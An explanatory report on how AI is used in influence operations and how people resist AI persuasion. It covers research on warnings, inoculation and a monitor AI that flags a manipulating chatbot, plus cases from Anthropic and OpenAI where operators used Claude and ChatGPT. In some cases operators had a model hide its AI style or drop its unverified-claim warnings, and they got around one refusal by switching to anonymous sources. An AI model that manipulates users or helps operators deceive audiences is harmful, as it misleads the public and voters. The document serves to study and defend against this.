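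Warnings do not always work either. In one version of the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told readers in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". Of these readers, 55.5 per cent still chose a promoted book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who got no warning, and the difference could be due to chance. People are used to sponsored products, and may not mind a nudge towards one book over another. The readers also had no existing opinion to defend, whereas someone whose political views are under attack has a reason to look for counterarguments. If the lack of an existing opinion explains the result, warnings will protect people least on subjects they have never thought about, such as a little-known candidate or a foreign conflict.

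### Practising beforehand

A more demanding approach teaches people how language models work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute role-playing exercise in which the player acts as a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers, and then choose the answer that earns a higher reward. They also write a persuasive message and see how a model can use emotional appeals.

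In the experiment, 274 Americans either played LLMimic or watched a video about the history of AI. An AI agent then asked them for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended a hotel. The agent's odds of success were 42 per cent lower among people who had played LLMimic, which would reduce a 50 per cent success rate to about 37 per cent. The interval is wide, from 4 to 65 per cent lower odds. No real money changed hands.

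LLMimic raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores didn't predict who resisted the agent, so it isn't clear why LLMimic worked. The agent's success rate fell for both the charity and the scam. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that such general resistance could also weaken useful persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise.

Inoculation shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise the technique later. The psychologist William McGuire proposed the idea in 1961, by analogy with vaccines. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (Komissarov, 2026) describes the best-known field test, which Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2022. They bought advertising slots on YouTube and showed about 5.4 million users 90-second videos on techniques such as emotional language, false choices between two options, and scapegoating. Viewers became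 better at identifying manipulative content, at a cost of about five cents a view. At that price, reaching ten million people would cost $500,000, which a government or a large platform could afford.

The protection fades unless people refresh it. In *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation*, Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied an online game in which players spread fake news. The effect lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly, but without regular tests they could no longer detect it after two months. The experiments on AI warnings and LLMimic measured resistance in the same session, so they don't show whether the effects would last even a week.

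Researchers also disagree about what inoculation teaches. If people learn to distrust everything, they will reject more false stories but also more true ones. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) takes the more hopeful side, although it directly compared its briefing on misinformation with only one other defence, a reminder to think about accuracy. It cites a less encouraging paper, *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, which found that inoculation made people better at telling true from false only when they also got a reminder about accuracy.

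The two findings are easier to reconcile given that true stories can use emotional language and false ones can be dry. The benefit therefore depends on what people are judging. If all the manipulative headlines in a test are false, people can identify them as false by spotting the technique. On a real news feed, spotting the technique often isn't enough to tell whether a story is true.

A more basic problem is that the YouTube videos taught people to recognise scapegoating and emotional language, while the most persuasive chatbots mostly present a large number of factual claims. Gemini 3 Pro also changed about as many minds on policy when it used few manipulative tactics as when it used many. Someone who has learned to spot the tactics may find nothing wrong with a polite message full of one-sided statistics. Orchinik and Rand's warning that the facts people hear may be selective fits this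 kind of persuasion better.

Software could help people notice manipulation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second AI that monitored users' conversations with the first and privately alerted them to possible manipulation. In a trial with 120 people, this cut the first AI's success at steering their decisions from 65.4 to 30.4 per cent. It also lowered the success rate of honest AI advisers by 8.6 percentage points.

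### When nobody gives a warning

Almost everyone who benefited from these protections knew they were talking to an AI, and most had read a warning or finished a lesson just before the conversation. A covert persona gives no such notice, so someone who has spent a month chatting about gardening with a supposed neighbour has no reason to recall a warning about language models when the neighbour brings up the election.

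A platform can't easily warn users that an account belongs to an influence operation, because it would first have to detect the account, and could then simply remove it. Labels on individual posts may not help much either. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study in which labels on synthetic social media content changed what people believed about AI's involvement but had little effect on whether they engaged with the content.

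A platform or government could instead warn everyone in advance. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning worked about as well as a specific one, which is encouraging because whoever issued the warning would not need to know what a given operator wanted. But its effect would have to last for months, and people would have to apply it to someone they believed was human. Hackenburg and colleagues came closer to those conditions in their British comparison with expert persuaders, where they left people to guess whether their partner was human, but they did not test any protection.

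General suspicion would also fall on innocent people. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, and told some that they would chat with another person. Only 64 per cent of those who sought advice from a human believed afterwards that they had. If more than a third doubted a real human under those conditions, a public campaign about AI personas could make people doubt many more, including real neighbours who want to talk about the election.

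A warning could avoid this by not mentioning AI and advising people to ask themselves what any stranger who brings up politics might want from them. Researchers have not yet tested such advice against a persona that has spent weeks earning someone's trust.

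## What have AI-assisted operations achieved so far?

In experiments, AI persuades people who have agreed to take part, but influence operators have to find their own audience. Most operators known to have used AI have reached only a small one. Those who reached a larger audience usually got their material onto radio stations, broadcasters or news sites that people already followed.

### What investigators can observe

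Investigators can count an operation's posts, views and likes, and check whether news outlets repeated its claims or officials replied, but none of this shows whether anyone changed their mind.

Views, news coverage and official denials don't show how many minds an operation changed. A view can come from someone scrolling past, an opponent watching in disgust, or a bot the operator paid for. Readers of an outlet that repeats a claim may have believed it already. An official denial shows that a claim worried the government, but officials can overestimate how many people believed it. But an operation that works through private messages could change minds and leave almost nothing for researchers to count.

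To measure an operation's effect on opinion, researchers need to know who saw the material and what those people thought before and afterwards. Eady and colleagues had most of this data for Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, but nobody seems to have published a similar study of an operation that used AI. The survey that used DCWeekly's articles comes closest, but the researchers showed participants the articles, so it can't measure how many people the real site persuaded.

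### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used Claude and rates eight of them on the Breakout Scale. Most of the content it found drew little or no response from real people. The content reached the most real people where state media distributed it.

| Operation | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan marketer's political tweets | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
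| LKM Company's fake news sites | Two | The network's own sites and matching accounts |
| Malaysian election platform | Two | Its own accounts and an invented news site |
| MEK-linked impersonation campaign | Two | The group's own media and accounts that amplified them |
| Iranian propaganda institutions | Three | Several platforms, including channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards |
| Invented news for Awami League supporters | Three | Several Bangladeshi channels on three platforms |
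| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Three | Several platforms, with about 300 fake influencer accounts |
| Central African radio station | Four | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets |
| Russian state-media staff | Not rated | RT, Sputnik and RIA Novosti |

A higher category doesn't always mean a bigger audience. The Bangladeshi operation was rated Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels, although Anthropic found no sign that they spread further. The MEK-linked operation was rated Category Two even though it was backed by television, satellite and shortwave radio.

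Audience size may also be the wrong test for some operations. In the campaign linked to the Emirates, the operator had Claude write testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. The operator also compiled files on UN investigators who had criticised the country's conduct in Sudan. Anthropic could not confirm whether any of this reached the people it was meant for. If it did, reaching a few dozen diplomats would have mattered more than getting even a large number of likes on the fake influencers' posts.

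### A radio station and four news desks

Radio Lengo Songo, the station in the Central African Republic, had an audience before its operators started using a language model. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017, according to an investigation by All Eyes on Wagner that Anthropic cites. Anthropic links the operator who used Claude to Politology, a Wagner influence unit that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over in late 2023.

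The operator supplied each day's topics and talking points, which were mostly pro-Russian and anti-French, and Claude turned them into scripts, graphics and posts. The operator told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look AI-written. The operation also had a scheme to get airtime for its material on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists. Claude refused one request, to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, and the operator switched to anonymous sources.

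Anthropic based its Category Four rating on the daily broadcasts and the local outlets that carried the material. It gave no listener figures, and nobody has measured whether listeners came to like Russia more. Banning the account removed a fast, cheap way to write material but could not stop the station from broadcasting.

AI played a similar part in Russian state media. Anthropic banned four accounts whose users were writing for outlets such as RT and Sputnik. One user, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian-language articles. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them look independently confirmed. This user also spread invented claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Another user wrote Spanish articles for Sputnik's Latin American service, and an employee of a state-owned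 outlet produced captions, voice-over scripts and headlines for live television.

Anthropic could match some of Claude's text to published material, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to words that were broadcast. It could not tell how much of the outlets' output involved Claude. These outlets would have broadcast something in those slots anyway, so their audience size does not measure what AI achieved. AI let each staff member produce more. In one case, the user told the model to drop its warnings that claims were unverified.

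### The Russian research centre and the Peruvian schools

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that hid behind seemingly independent researchers and journalists.

The Russian operation targeted Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. The operation's Social Research Center claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators ran the center through a persona called Mia Clark, who hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026).

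OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre. Many contained original research by these employees, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. ChatGPT could have written the articles in an afternoon, so the operators presumably wanted something it couldn't supply, such as people with real names who could interview experts. By contrast, the supposed Israeli institute that OpenAI had exposed in August filled its website with copied work. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, but its social media posts typically got few views, and OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three.

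OpenAI rated the Latin American operation Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) attributes the rating to a hoax in Peru, so the research centre doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. The operators reported that they had posed as a regional education authority in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

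A politician's reaction is enough to put an operation in Category Five, but this politician probably already disliked Bandera's admirers, and the hoax provided an occasion to say so. The hoax also depended on a school believing an email and on old grievances between Poles and Ukrainians, neither of which required a language model.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that in most of the campaigns OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create the content. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI therefore looked for outside evidence and found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press.

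The operators used ChatGPT for some fakes, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. According to Antoniuk, some of the claims reached enough people that fact-checkers and officials had to rebut them. But these fakes were a small part of what the operators asked ChatGPT to do. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work, as many people do, and that in this case "it helped get them caught".

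### The Iranian bylines

AI was more useful to the Iranian operation, whose operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the US-Iran conflict and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, in roughly a dozen outlets, between July 2025 and October 2026. One of the outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers.

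Some of these placements were harder to get than others. NPR, citing NBC News, reported that the London-based Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another persona posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, where anyone can sign up and staff don't review posts before publication.

The same operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few views, likes or replies. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The comparison is imperfect because the operators put more effort into each article than into each comment. But they used the same AI for both, and the articles did better because editors published them to an existing readership.

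Another operation, meant to flood Facebook comment sections, also failed. OpenAI found no comment with ten or more likes, replies or shares, and most had none. Bot Mutiny reports that among the 30 covert operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed content in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

AI gave the Iranians English that read well enough for legitimate outlets to publish. Linvill says a similar operation would have struggled to produce this a few years ago. That seems right, although the Iranians could also have hired people who could write, as the Russian centre did. OpenAI says that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" and used AI to make some of the work easier.

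### Elections from 2024 to 2026

The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) notes that many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election" in the United States, with a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. For the rest, they estimated that someone without AI could have made similar content for a few hundred dollars at most. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections.

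These findings measure how much deceptive AI content existed, and they probably miss a good deal of it. A fact-checker can often tell that a video is fake, but has little reason to ask whether a language model wrote a false post. Neither measures how many votes such content changed.

By 2026, AI had become common in open campaigning. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million before the midterms, compared with about $50,000 worth in the 2024 cycle. The project thinks the new figure is almost certainly too low. Most of the $137 million presumably paid for showing the advertisements, since making them with AI is cheap.

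Campaigns and their allies mostly advertise in their own names, so these advertisements were not influence operations in the usual sense, but they did test AI content on a large audience. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the advertisements failed to sway voters, and that Republican strategists said after heavy losses that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year and the target of the false accusation in October, won his Senate race in Texas.

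An election result is poor evidence of whether AI-generated messages changed votes. Talarico won despite the fakes, but they could still have reduced his vote. The candidates who lost after running AI advertisements might have lost by more without them. To separate a message's effect from the rest of the campaign, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see it.

Foreign operators also targeted the US midterms. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes invented claims about Democrats, AI-manipulated videos of celebrities and posts impersonating news outlets. Researchers regarded all of these as familiar tactics. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reports that people familiar with US intelligence considered Russia more aggressive than China or Iran. Officials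 feared that foreign operators would use chatbots to plan whole campaigns, but in mid-October it wasn't clear that any were doing so.

### The 2026 Iran war

AI-made propaganda reached its largest audiences during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Iranian diplomats posted AI-generated jokes and memes about American leaders on social media. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) cites an analysis by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that the diplomats' accounts got nearly a billion views and 22 million likes in 50 days, 30 times what they had been getting before the war.

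AI didn't cause all of that increase, because an embassy's posts would attract far more attention during a war even without AI-generated images. The accounts were also openly Iranian, so most people who shared the jokes knew they came from Iran.

Explosive Media, which made a series of cartoons in the style of Lego films, was less open about its backing. It said it was independent, but a representative told the BBC that the Iranian government was a customer. With AI, the group could make a two-minute video in about a day. The videos showed Donald Trump as a plastic figure and were obviously not real footage. They probably spread because people found them funny. Producing something entertaining every day while a war was in the news may have been more useful to Iran than producing a perfect fake.

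Other material did try to deceive. One video appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln on fire after an Iranian strike, and President Trump condemned Iran's use of AI for disinformation. Recorded Future also cites Cyabra, a company that tracks online disinformation. Cyabra found 47 fake accounts sharing AI-generated scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. The accounts had over 40 million views in total, and hundreds of the videos probably came from two or three prompts.

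If the views were real, that is a striking exception to the usual failure of fake accounts. At €10 for 90,000 fake views, an operator could buy 40 million for about €4,400. Cyabra's count doesn't show whether anyone did, how many Americans watched the videos, or whether any of them turned against the war.

Iranian state media also broadcast an AI-generated video of a huge crowd supporting the government. But when real crowds gathered in Tehran, some people dismissed genuine press photographs of them as AI-generated. Fakes may have made viewers doubt both sides' pictures, an effect that view counts don't measure.

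Recorded Future concludes that AI accelerated what Iran was already doing and did not create new abilities. It also says that AI-generated content let Iran shape how people saw the war. The evidence for acceleration is good, but the evidence that perceptions changed is almost entirely views and likes.

The Storm-2035 network survived a removal by Meta in early 2026. Within a day of the first strikes, it switched from posts supporting Scottish independence and attacking the British monarchy to messages supporting the Iranian government. It could adapt this quickly because its accounts were already running, and AI made it easier to supply them with new pictures and text.

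### The case that the fears are exaggerated

The researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that cheaper false content would change little. People who want false stories can already find more than they have time to read, and most other people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources. Better fakes add little because a crude edit or an old photograph with a new caption often convinces people who want to believe it. Simon and Altay extended the argument to elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025).

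On this view, operators struggle to get attention, and AI mostly gives them more text. With a language model, the Internet Research Agency, for example, could have written ten times as many tweets, but the same accounts would have posted them to the same followers. Eady and colleagues found that a very small group of users received most of the agency's tweets, so the same group would have received most of the extra ones.

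The evidence since 2023 largely suggests that reaching an audience remains difficult even with AI. Most of the operations Anthropic reported found hardly any real audience, and those that did had a radio station or a state broadcaster. Editors had to accept the articles published under the Iranian bylines. Even in the chatbot experiments, finding people to talk to cost far more than running the model. But some of this evidence comes from operators who used AI to do old jobs faster, so it is weaker evidence of what an operation designed around AI could achieve.

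### The case that distribution will get cheaper too

*Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) argues that generative AI and AI agents are transforming influence operations, although questions remain about whether the campaigns influence public opinion. Agents can do more than write. If they could win a following inside online communities, as Schroeder and colleagues predict, an operator could use software to build an audience instead of buying advertisements or a radio station.

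None of the nine operations Anthropic reported built a large following this way, so this remains mostly a forecast. But AI already helps with distribution. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to write to editors, and an agent could send a different pitch to every small news site in the world. This tactic would probably work best at first, because editors who received hundreds of such pitches would start checking who wrote them.

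Chatbots could also become a channel for influence operations. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the accusation against Talarico within a day, and the operators didn't have to pay for the extra audience. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1 per cent considered AI their most credible source, so many may be sceptical of what they read there.

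### The operations nobody has found

Companies and researchers can only describe the operations they discover, and clumsy ones are easier to discover, so the known cases may understate how often operations succeed. Suppose 80 of 100 operations are clumsy and 20 are skilled, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the skilled ones. Suppose also that 5 per cent of clumsy operations and half of skilled ones find a real audience. Then 14 of the 100 find one, but only three of the 42 known operations do, or about 7 per cent.

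In the fairly successful Iranian operation, invented journalists published for about 15 months before OpenAI exposed them, which it could do because the operators used ChatGPT. If they had run an open-weight model, OpenAI would have had nothing to find. Government help is also declining. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports weaker cooperation before the midterms between the federal government and its partners in the states and industry. The small number of known successes in 2026 is therefore less reassuring than it would have been two years earlier.

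AI companies also ban some operations before the operations can find an audience. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM Company's network early, which may partly explain why the network's audience was small.

Other biases run in the opposite direction. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, and the typical misuse it left out may well have achieved less. Operations that succeed in public are also easier to discover, because a video seen by hundreds of thousands of people is likely to reach a fact-checker. It is hard to imagine an operation swaying a whole country through public posts and staying hidden, but much easier to imagine one secretly winning over a few hundred people in private groups, or a dozen officials. Nobody knows how common these smaller operations are.

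Leaked documents can expose influence operations even when they aren't clumsy online. In February 2026 the journalism organisation Forbidden Stories and its partners published internal documents from Politology, the group that Anthropic connects to the Central African radio station. According to Lautman, the leak exposed more than 60 Russian operatives who recruited journalists, worked with politicians and paid local media to publish stories. All Eyes on Wagner later found that Politology was also paying for ChatGPT and Claude while it was still paying newspapers to print its stories.
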